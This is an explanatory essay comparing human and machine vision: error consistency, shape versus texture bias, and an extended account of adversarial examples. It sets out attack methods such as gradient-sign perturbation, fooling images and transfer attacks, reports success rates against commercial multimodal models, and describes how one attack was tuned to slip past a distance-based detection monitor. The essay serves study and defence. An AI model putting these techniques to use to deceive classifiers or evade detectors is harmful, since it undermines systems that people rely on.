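People's mean log-odds of a correct answer on undistorted pictures was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If blur lowers their accuracy to 70%, the log-odds fall to 0.85 and the score is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. A moderate blur and a moderate loss of contrast can then count as equally hard, even though their physical settings can't be compared directly. The scores fell into four groups, from nearly normal pictures to ones on which people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with models.

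The researchers tested 31 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch influence the processing of every other from the first layer on. A vision-language model, such as CLIP, learns from pictures together with text. Each model's score combined kappa with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers give the same wrong label to pictures they both get wrong. They then divided this score by the corresponding score between people.

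Vision-language models came closest to people overall. On moderately hard pictures, CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on clean pictures. On very hard pictures, the transformers came about as close to people as the vision-language models did, and the CNNs fell far behind. Under strong blur and strong noise, kappa between CNNs and people dropped almost to zero, so a person's errors were almost no help in predicting which pictures a CNN would get wrong.

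No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. On moderately hard pictures, though, people and models gave some of the same wrong answers, presumably because the distorted picture did resemble something else. With low contrast, people and models largely agreed about which pictures were too faded to recognise, but often gave them different wrong names.

Only four people saw each condition, and the models date from roughly 2014 to 2023. The ranking is therefore better evidence about families of models than about the multimodal systems of late 2026, which are trained on far more data.

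### Which category gets mistaken for which

A classifier might mistake 30% of blurred cats for dogs but only 2% of blurred dogs for cats. Neither accuracy nor kappa shows this imbalance. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked for such one-way confusions in the data from 2018.

The 16 categories form 120 pairs. For each pair, they compared how often the first category was mistaken for the second with how often the second was mistaken for the first. Breadth is the share of pairs in which the two rates differ, and strength is the average size of the difference in those pairs.

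| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| All networks together | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Networks trained on mixed noise | 0.58 | 0.03 |

In many pairs of categories, people mistook one for the other slightly more often than the reverse. The networks showed this imbalance in fewer pairs, but it was much stronger. The three standard networks' errors differed from people's even though their accuracy was not significantly different. The wrong answer that accounted for most of a network's errors also tended to change with the type of distortion, while for people it was more often the same one.

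Training on noise removed the networks' strong one-way confusions, but their errors were still less widespread than people's. This narrow, weak pattern matched neither people nor ordinary networks. A single index of overall imbalance would not have shown the difference from people, because the noise-trained networks scored similarly to people on it.

Breadth can be misleading because it counts any pair whose two rates differ at all. A few slips of attention can make people's errors look widespread, and more trials produce more such pairs. Caglar and colleagues found that individual people had lower breadth than the group because each had done fewer trials. The difference in strength between people and networks is harder to explain this way. Each person's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the averages for standard networks and those trained on a range of distortions were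 between 0.121 and 0.154.

The researchers also analysed 15 newer systems. Those with the most human-like error consistency, including CLIP, had a breadth of 0.50, compared with 0.92 for people, when results for each distortion were pooled across all its strengths. So even the models closest to people on kappa distribute their mistakes differently. These experiments used only 16 categories, and nobody has comparable human data for the hundreds of categories that many classifiers use.

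### Outlines without surfaces

Noise and blur damage an object's outline and surface together. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues separated the two in a study comparing people with more than 200 networks, published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to the news agency dpa-AFX in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"), the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and some became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept its inner details but destroyed the overall outline.

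No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Models trained on pictures and text together were closer to people overall, which matches Xu and colleagues' ranking, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the models failed. Their answers for cats and butterflies included crossword puzzle, window grille and chain mail (Deutschlandfunk, *Studie*, 2026).

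Those answers make some sense, because a cat made of little crosses does contain a grid of crosses, and ImageNet's thousand categories include crossword puzzles and chain mail. People assume the question is about the animal, but an ordinary classifier can't be told this. Its answers may therefore come more from labeling the texture instead of the animal than from failing to detect the outline. The black silhouettes are better evidence of a difference in ability because they have no texture to label instead.

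In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people classified pictures of computer-generated objects by shape or by texture, as instructed. When the pictures had an outline but no shading, people were right about the shape in 87% of trials and about the texture in 56%. Five leading networks, which received no such instruction, named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. They often named neither, so even if either answer counts as correct, they fall well short of people's 87% on shape. They also named the shape more often than the texture, so it is too simple to say that networks classify by texture.

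People and networks also differ in how much they rely on the whole outline of an object rather than its pieces. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, rearranged the parts of animal silhouettes, leaving the local curves intact. This made people worse at recognising the animals but hardly changed the networks' performance. A network would behave this way if it recognised animals by parts such as ears and paws, regardless of their position.

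Newer models vary a good deal in how well they use the arrangement of a picture's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduced pairs of pictures built from the same pieces in different arrangements, with one showing a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A model has to use the arrangement to get both right. The best performers were transformers trained either on pictures without labels, such as DINOv2, or on pictures with text, such as SigLIP2.

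### How much of the gap comes from the training data?

People grow up seeing shadows, cartoons, road signs, fog and dusk, while ImageNet consists mostly of clear photographs. Perhaps a network trained on everything a person sees would make the same mistakes as people. If so, the results of these experiments would reflect ImageNet more than how networks generalise.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. In their 2019 work, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer indicated the category. When they trained ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures, its share of answers based on shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture and the objects were the same, so the preference for texture is not a fixed property of that network.

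The order of the training material can also matter. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training imitated the development of eyesight. They started with blurry, low-contrast, washed-out pictures, like those a newborn sees, and gradually received sharper ones. These networks relied on shape more than standard models and large vision-language models did, although the larger of the two training sets had only 1.5 million images.

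Training on more images also seems to help. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) had 50 people and 1,038 networks recognise bananas, shovels and other everyday objects from broken-up outlines. In an earlier account of this research, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), people did well with only a few fragments, whereas most networks barely beat chance. Only networks trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance.

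People may have about as much visual data as CLIP, depending on what counts as an example. A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 79 million seconds of vision. At three glances a second, that makes some 240 million views, the same order of magnitude as CLIP's 400 million pictures. Most of those views show the same few rooms and faces, though, and hardly any come with a label. Even so, children between four and six go by shape in 88% of cue-conflict pictures, according to the work on the developmental diet.

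The position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the texture bias of purely feed-forward CNNs, which process a picture in one pass from input to output, comes from their architecture. Kayyam argues that more data and altered training pictures will not remove the bias, and that networks need new components that relate distant regions of a picture to each other. The repainted ImageNet is evidence against this view if "texture bias" means which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. The view is more plausible if the term means failing to use the overall arrangement of parts, because a network can favour shape over texture by relying on short stretches of outline. Baker and Elder also tried changes to the training and architecture meant to make networks more brain-like, but the networks still did not become sensitive to the arrangement.

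Xu and colleagues' comparison roughly controls for training data. All of their CNNs and most of their vision transformers were trained on the same ImageNet collection, yet the two families made different errors. The versions of CLIP that process pictures with a CNN were trained on very different data, but like ordinary CNNs, they did relatively better on moderately hard pictures than on very hard ones. Both results suggest that architecture matters, but they do not prove it, because training procedures differed along with the architectures. Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the similarity within each family comes from training.

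The objection is right that the size of the gap depends heavily on the data, and that a result for ImageNet networks does not carry over to every image model. But there is still a difference in generalisation. ResNet-50 learned to rely on texture from photographs in which shape would have worked as well, and had to be trained on repainted pictures to change this. People rely on shape, so this is a difference in inductive bias. It is unknown whether people would rely on shape if they had seen only those photographs, because nobody can restrict a person's visual experience to ImageNet.

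## What is an adversarial example?

To make an adversarial example, someone searches for a slight change that makes a particular model fail. Noise and blur, by contrast, damage a picture in the same way whichever model receives it.

### The definition

Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). Let f(x) be the class to which the classifier gives the highest probability, and suppose that this is the correct class, y. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ, where δ is a list of changes, one for each number in x, such that

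f(x + δ) ≠ y, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The limit ε (epsilon) is called the perturbation budget. Every number in x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a picture. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class t beforehand and needs f(x + δ) = t, which is harder than causing just any error.

The idea of an adversarial example depends on human judgment, although the formula has no term for it. The budget is meant to keep the change so small that a person would still call a photograph of a cat "cat". With a large enough budget, an attacker could turn the photograph into one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct answer.

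### What the budget means in pixels

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, a common choice, lets each value move by up to 8 of these steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Each change is small, but the attacker can change every value at once. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 options within the budget, which allows up to 17^3,072 different pictures. That number has about 3,780 digits, and the attacker needs only one picture that the classifier gets wrong.

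A limit per pixel is easy to compute and enforce, but it only roughly captures whether a person would see a difference. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), a change that alters all pixels by the same amount becomes visible at about 15 steps, while one that alters some pixels much more than others becomes visible only when the largest single change reaches about 100 steps. The same limit can therefore permit a visible change of the first kind and rule out an invisible change of the second. It also rules out many harmless changes, such as shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel. Nobody notices the shift, but the values along a sharp edge may change by 100 steps or more.

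### Ostriches and a panda

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect in image networks and described it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers had generally assumed that if a network classified a picture correctly, it would also classify nearly identical pictures correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by searching for the smallest change to a picture, measured across all its pixels together, that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", though the typical change to a pixel value was less than 2 steps out of 255.

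Random changes are far less effective than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still got 51% of them right.

Adversarial examples also limit what closeness to the training examples can guarantee. Bonnasse-Gahot found that networks tend to be right about pictures that are close to a training example in the networks' internal spaces. But an adversarial example is about as close as it can be, measured in pixels, to a picture the network classifies correctly, and the network still gets it wrong.

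The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed the colour values by about one step out of 255, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When they gave it only the pattern of changes, its top answer was "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so it evidently did not recognise a gibbon in the pattern alone.

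For handwritten digits, the limit on how much each pixel could change was much larger, at 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps. These changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught few of the errors.

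The search uses the same mathematics as training. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for the pixels. If making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the error, the attacker brightens it by ε, the largest change allowed, and if it would lower the error, the attacker darkens it by ε. Goodfellow and colleagues write the result as x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where x is the original picture, J is the error and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. This method calculates the gradient once per picture, while stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate it at each one.

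### Confident answers to meaningless images

An attacker who doesn't need to stay close to a real picture can search for any image that a network classifies with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) called these "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their program randomly changed a collection of images, kept the changes that raised the network's confidence in some class, and repeated the process. Within 50 rounds, it had produced an image for each digit that looked like static to people, but that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

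AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was about 22%, although 45 classes had an image that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. When the program built images from regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

These patterned images shared features with the objects the network identified. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People would not name the objects unprompted, but they can often see where the label came from once they know it. For many of the images, the network's confidence fell slightly when the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element. This fits Baker and Elder's finding that networks can recognise an animal from its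 parts regardless of how the parts are arranged.

The network's confidence isn't justified, because it could have given each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.1%, although "baseball" may be the best label on its fixed list for red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues also added a class for fooling images and retrained the networks. The digit classifiers learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the program kept finding new ones after many rounds of retraining.

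Some networks classify random noise with confidence, so finding an input that fools them takes no search. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, and for 98% of them it put more than half of its probability on a single digit. A CIFAR-10 network did the same with 93% of noise images and labeled about half of those "frog". A network made of bell-shaped units, similar to the Gaussian kernel method, did this with none of the noise images in the digit test. The difference matches how ReLU networks and Gaussian kernels behave far from their training examples.

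### Drastic changes that leave the answer the same

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the definition. The change must now be larger than some limit, and the model must still give the original, correct answer:

D(x, x′) > ε_L, and f(x′) = y

Here x′ is the altered picture and D is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, a distance of 16 is about as large as the content of the picture. At that distance the objects look like coloured noise, but the network still gives the original label with almost 100% confidence.

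Five people tried to name the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, with "cannot tell" as one of the options.

| Distance from the original | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| Network correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This was a small pilot, with 12 to 23 answers for each distance above zero. The network's score was perfect partly because the search was designed to preserve its answer and Borji kept only pictures for which that worked. The search almost always succeeded, which is more informative than the score.

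The network labels these pictures correctly, but it is unlikely to be better than people at reading damaged pictures. When Borji added random noise of the same size, a second network got only about 15% of the pictures right, so such networks are not generally good at recognizing heavily damaged pictures. Other networks also recognized the specially altered pictures much less often than the first network did. On average, they gave the original label about 36% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 10% of the time on ImageNet photographs, where the figure fell to zero with larger changes. So the first network was still responding to something largely peculiar to it.

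A preference for texture doesn't seem to explain the result either. The changes destroyed the pictures' texture much faster than their edges, so a model that relies more on shape should have done better. But when Borji tried a small vision transformer, it did slightly worse than a second CNN.

Training on ordinary adversarial examples did not remove the effect. Monitors that check for low confidence flagged none of the altered pictures, but a monitor that measured each picture's distance from normal ones in the network's internal space flagged all of them. When Borji changed the search to penalize that distance slightly, this monitor also flagged none, and the attack worked as well as before.

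### Why the same image fools different models

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one model also fools others. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half. They trained networks A and B, with different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, with the same layer sizes as A, on the other. They altered test digits to fool A and gave the altered digits to B and C.

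| Change to the digits | Errors by B (same data as A) | Errors by C (different data) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (size about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to size 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes had only a modest effect on network C, but the enlarged ones caused about 16 times as many errors as random noise of the same size. C was trained on none of the digits used to train A. If adversarial examples depended only on one network's random starting weights or its particular training examples, they would not have affected C this much.

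Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against one network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Some agreement is expected because certain digits look alike, and even the network of bell-shaped units matched the first network's wrong answer in 54.3% of their shared errors. The higher rate for the linear classifier still suggests that it and the first network had learned similar rules.

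Transfer is therefore some of the best evidence that these models share a way of generalising that differs from people's. Geirhos and colleagues likewise found that models share mistakes with each other far more often than with people. But we can't tell from transfer whether models generalise alike because of their design or because of real patterns in the data that people don't use. People may also generalise this way to a small extent. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reports that images optimised against many models at once sometimes look more meaningful to people.

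Reverse examples transfer poorly between networks on natural pictures, and some fooling images work on only one network, so both are weaker evidence that networks share a rule. They do show how far a particular network's answers can differ from people's.

### Attacks on the multimodal models of 2026

Transfer also lets an attacker target a commercial model without access to its weights, by making the image against public models. Current chatbots that accept pictures, known as multimodal large language models, answer in free text instead of choosing from a list of classes, so researchers have to decide when a description counts as a successful attack.

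In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues altered pictures to try to make models describe each one as if it were another, randomly chosen target picture. Each model described the altered picture and the target, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5. They tested three budgets.

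| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |

The criterion is fairly lenient, since under the rating instructions, descriptions that have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details score 0.5 to 0.7. Success rates fall as the threshold rises, and for many models they approach zero at the strictest settings. In one striking case, though, several models described an altered photograph of an ostrich as people riding an elephant. Other descriptions mixed the original with the target. When the original was a toy fire engine and the target was a picture of geese, models tended to report ducks or geese beside a colourful dock, and one called the image a surreal composite.

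Giving a model more time to reason was not a reliable defence. On GPT-5.5, the attack success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no consistent improvement. This makes sense if the error arises when the model first converts the picture into internal numbers, because the reasoning then starts from a wrong description of it.

Other attacks also work on commercial models. In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that their attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and commercial models. The same month, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* success rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 93% without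 sending the target model any queries while making the image. These are best-case rates from a different attack than Nie and colleagues', so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether newer models are harder to fool.

Susceptibility varies a lot among smaller models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that made one model call a military tank an ambulance, but succeeded only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, whatever the budget. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), which used a budget of 8/255, the most susceptible model depended on the task, and the altered images fooled none of four models on geometry problems. A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. When Nie and colleagues tested their attack and an older one on GPT-5.4, both with a budget of 16/255, theirs succeeded 77.2% of the time and the older one 29.1%.

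The 16/255 results are weaker evidence than the panda example that models differ from people. The budget is about 16 times larger, and slightly above the level at which evenly spread changes became visible in the 2015 comparison. Nie and colleagues judged how noticeable their changes were by calculating their size, not by asking people. When they amplified the changes, they could see outlines related to the target picture, so the models may have been responding partly to a faint version of something that people would also recognise if it were stronger. This objection applies less to the 8/255 results, where the attack still succeeded on the three models in 40% to 53% of attempts.

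## Why can a barely visible change flip a confident prediction?

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Some attribute them to small changes that add up across thousands of pixels, others to patterns in photographs that people can't see, and others to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Not all of these explanations imply that a model follows a different rule from ours.

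### Small shifts that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the simplest kind of classifier. Suppose it only has to decide whether a CIFAR-10 picture shows a cat. It multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2.4 gives 92%. Let the weights have an average size of 0.05, some positive and some negative. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every colour value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each shift lowers the score by only about 0.0016, but all 3,072 shifts push it the same way:

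3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

The score falls from 2.4 to −2.4, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 92% to 8%.

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equal in size and each value moves up or down at random, the score typically changes by 0.05 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.09. The confidence then changes by less than one percentage point. The aligned shifts change the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' digit network withstood random noise much larger than the adversarial changes that made it misclassify images.

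A deep ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. Although the whole network is not linear, Goodfellow and colleagues propose that it behaves almost linearly around a typical picture. The best evidence is the success of their one-step attack, which moves in a straight line and would not work if the score soon stopped changing linearly. The explanation also covers simple linear classifiers, which attackers can fool too. Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

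*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly by calculating exactly where a network's straight pieces begin and end along the line from a picture to its adversarial version. It reports that the two pictures lay on different pieces, and that the line between them crossed more pieces than lines in random directions did. The researchers conclude that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out the strict version, in which both pictures share one straight piece, but a looser version is still possible because the score can fall fairly steadily along a line that crosses many pieces.

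A more serious gap is that linear classifiers don't always suffer from adversarial examples, as *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) helps explain why by comparing a linear classifier with a true rule that is also linear. If the two rules were identical, any change that flipped the classifier's answer would also flip the correct answer, so it wouldn't count as adversarial. When the two sets of weights point in very different directions, an attacker can change the classifier's score a lot while hardly affecting the correct answer. Linearity therefore explains how small shifts add up, but not why a network's weights should differ from what people look for.

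### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

One possible reason is that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means f tends to be higher for the first class than for the second. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most harmful change allowed to every picture, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a faint pattern spread over the whole picture can be as useful to the model as a tail or ears.

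Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist by building a training set in which almost nothing else was worth learning:

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the CIFAR-10 training pictures.
2. They chose a new class for each training picture. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they took the next class on the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
3. They altered each picture slightly to make the network assign it to the new class. The total change had a length of at most 0.5, which is about 2 brightness steps out of 255 for each colour value if spread evenly.
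4. They labelled the altered picture with the new class. To a person, it was still a picture of a cat, with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with the correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

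| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person would learn nothing from the random labels, and would learn from the next-class labels to call cats deer. The new network trained on the next-class labels could have learned this too, since the visible content predicted those labels perfectly, and it would then have scored close to zero on the test. Instead it classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

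This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar fragile patterns, so a change that exploits one network's patterns often works on another. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class pictures, the architectures that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by the original ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

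### Features, bugs or copying?

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019, with answers from the original team. One concern was that the alterations might have included faint traces of features that people do use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten features that provably withstand small changes. A linear classifier that used only those features and was trained on the random-label pictures classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When trained on the next-class pictures, it got only 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing. Robust features therefore explain some of the success with random labels, perhaps more than a linear classifier can detect, but Goh found no sign that they helped with next-class labels.

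*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these mistakes classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the second network partly copies it.

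In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that copying useful features is exactly what they meant. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green, and a second network can learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake. Wallace's objection also applies less well to the random labels. Unlike the mistakes in Wallace's experiment, these labels did not depend on what was in each picture, so any information about them had to come from the alterations.

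Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for adversarial changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random weights, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then labelled each altered picture with the class after its true one and trained a new network on them. That network classified 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly and gave the next class for 75.9%, so it learned from the labels roughly what a person would have learned.

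Nakkiran repeated the original next-class experiment using an ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255. The new network gave the correct class for 23.7% of test pictures and the next class for 40.4%, so it used the visible content as well as the hidden patterns.

Adversarial examples can arise where no hidden patterns exist. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and a simple rule for this task withstands shifts of 0.9 in every pixel. Once the network had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the examples did not have this weakness.

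Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning errors peculiar to one trained network, and claim only that fixing the bugs would not be enough. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is. They first repeated the mislabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for next-class labels. They then attacked a ResNet-50 and measured how much the outputs changed in four other networks trained in the same way from different random weights. In the table, an adversarial example counts as a bug if those outputs changed by less than a tenth as much as they do between ordinary pictures of the two classes.

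| Budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Bugs among successful attacks | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

Very small changes mostly exploit bugs specific to one network, but at 8/255 an ordinary attack almost always finds something the other networks also respond to. The bugs are fragile. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial examples made to fool only one network, about 86% returned to their original class, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong class.

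This method can't fully separate patterns in the data from quirks the networks share. The four comparison networks have the same architecture and training as the attacked one, so a weakness common to all ResNet-50s would count as a feature. The mislabelling experiment is better evidence on this point, because its hidden patterns helped new networks classify ordinary photographs.

It is also unclear how foreign these patterns are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network might rely heavily on a few pixels of whisker, which an attacker can easily change, while a person relies on the whole face. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because a network should be able to learn good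 representations of pictures from them alone if they were as useful as ordinary features.

### Why errors lie close by in high dimensions

The geometric explanation does not depend on hidden patterns. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced photographs with points on two spheres that share a centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to identify each point's sphere. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more.

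A deliberate search still found errors on the spheres themselves, within the region the training data covered. The nearest error it found was, on average, 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier that errs on a fixed share of the inner sphere must have errors close to most of its points. The average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

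Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the classifier's accuracy, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For an accuracy of 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. The limit is then about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000, although two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

The reason is that almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction we call north. Errors are farthest from the other points when they are gathered in a cap around the north pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface stretches almost to the equator, so nearly every point is close to it. Gilmer and colleagues trained three quite different architectures on the spheres, and all of them came close to the theoretical limit on how far errors can be from other points.

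The theorem holds regardless of how the classifier works. If a person misjudged 1% of the points, most points would still be close to one they got wrong. On this account, we should expect adversarial examples from any slightly imperfect classifier, so they are not evidence that a model has learned an unusual rule.

However, the theorem does not fit real pictures well. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the MNIST digits and lay 6.59 away from the digits on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times as far away as the network's were, so something about the network must explain why its errors were so close. A 2026 textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence*, also treats the theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain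 practical adversarial examples by itself.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked the assumptions behind several theorems of this kind. Some of those theorems require each class to be spread fairly smoothly through image space. In three image datasets, however, the share of the space each class filled shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. When the researchers put their measurements into one of the theorems, it gave a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero.

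Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. For a classifier based on CLIP, the average squared change per colour value needed for an attack was about ten times smaller in pictures 400 pixels wide than in pictures 64 pixels wide. The total squared change still rose about fourfold, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

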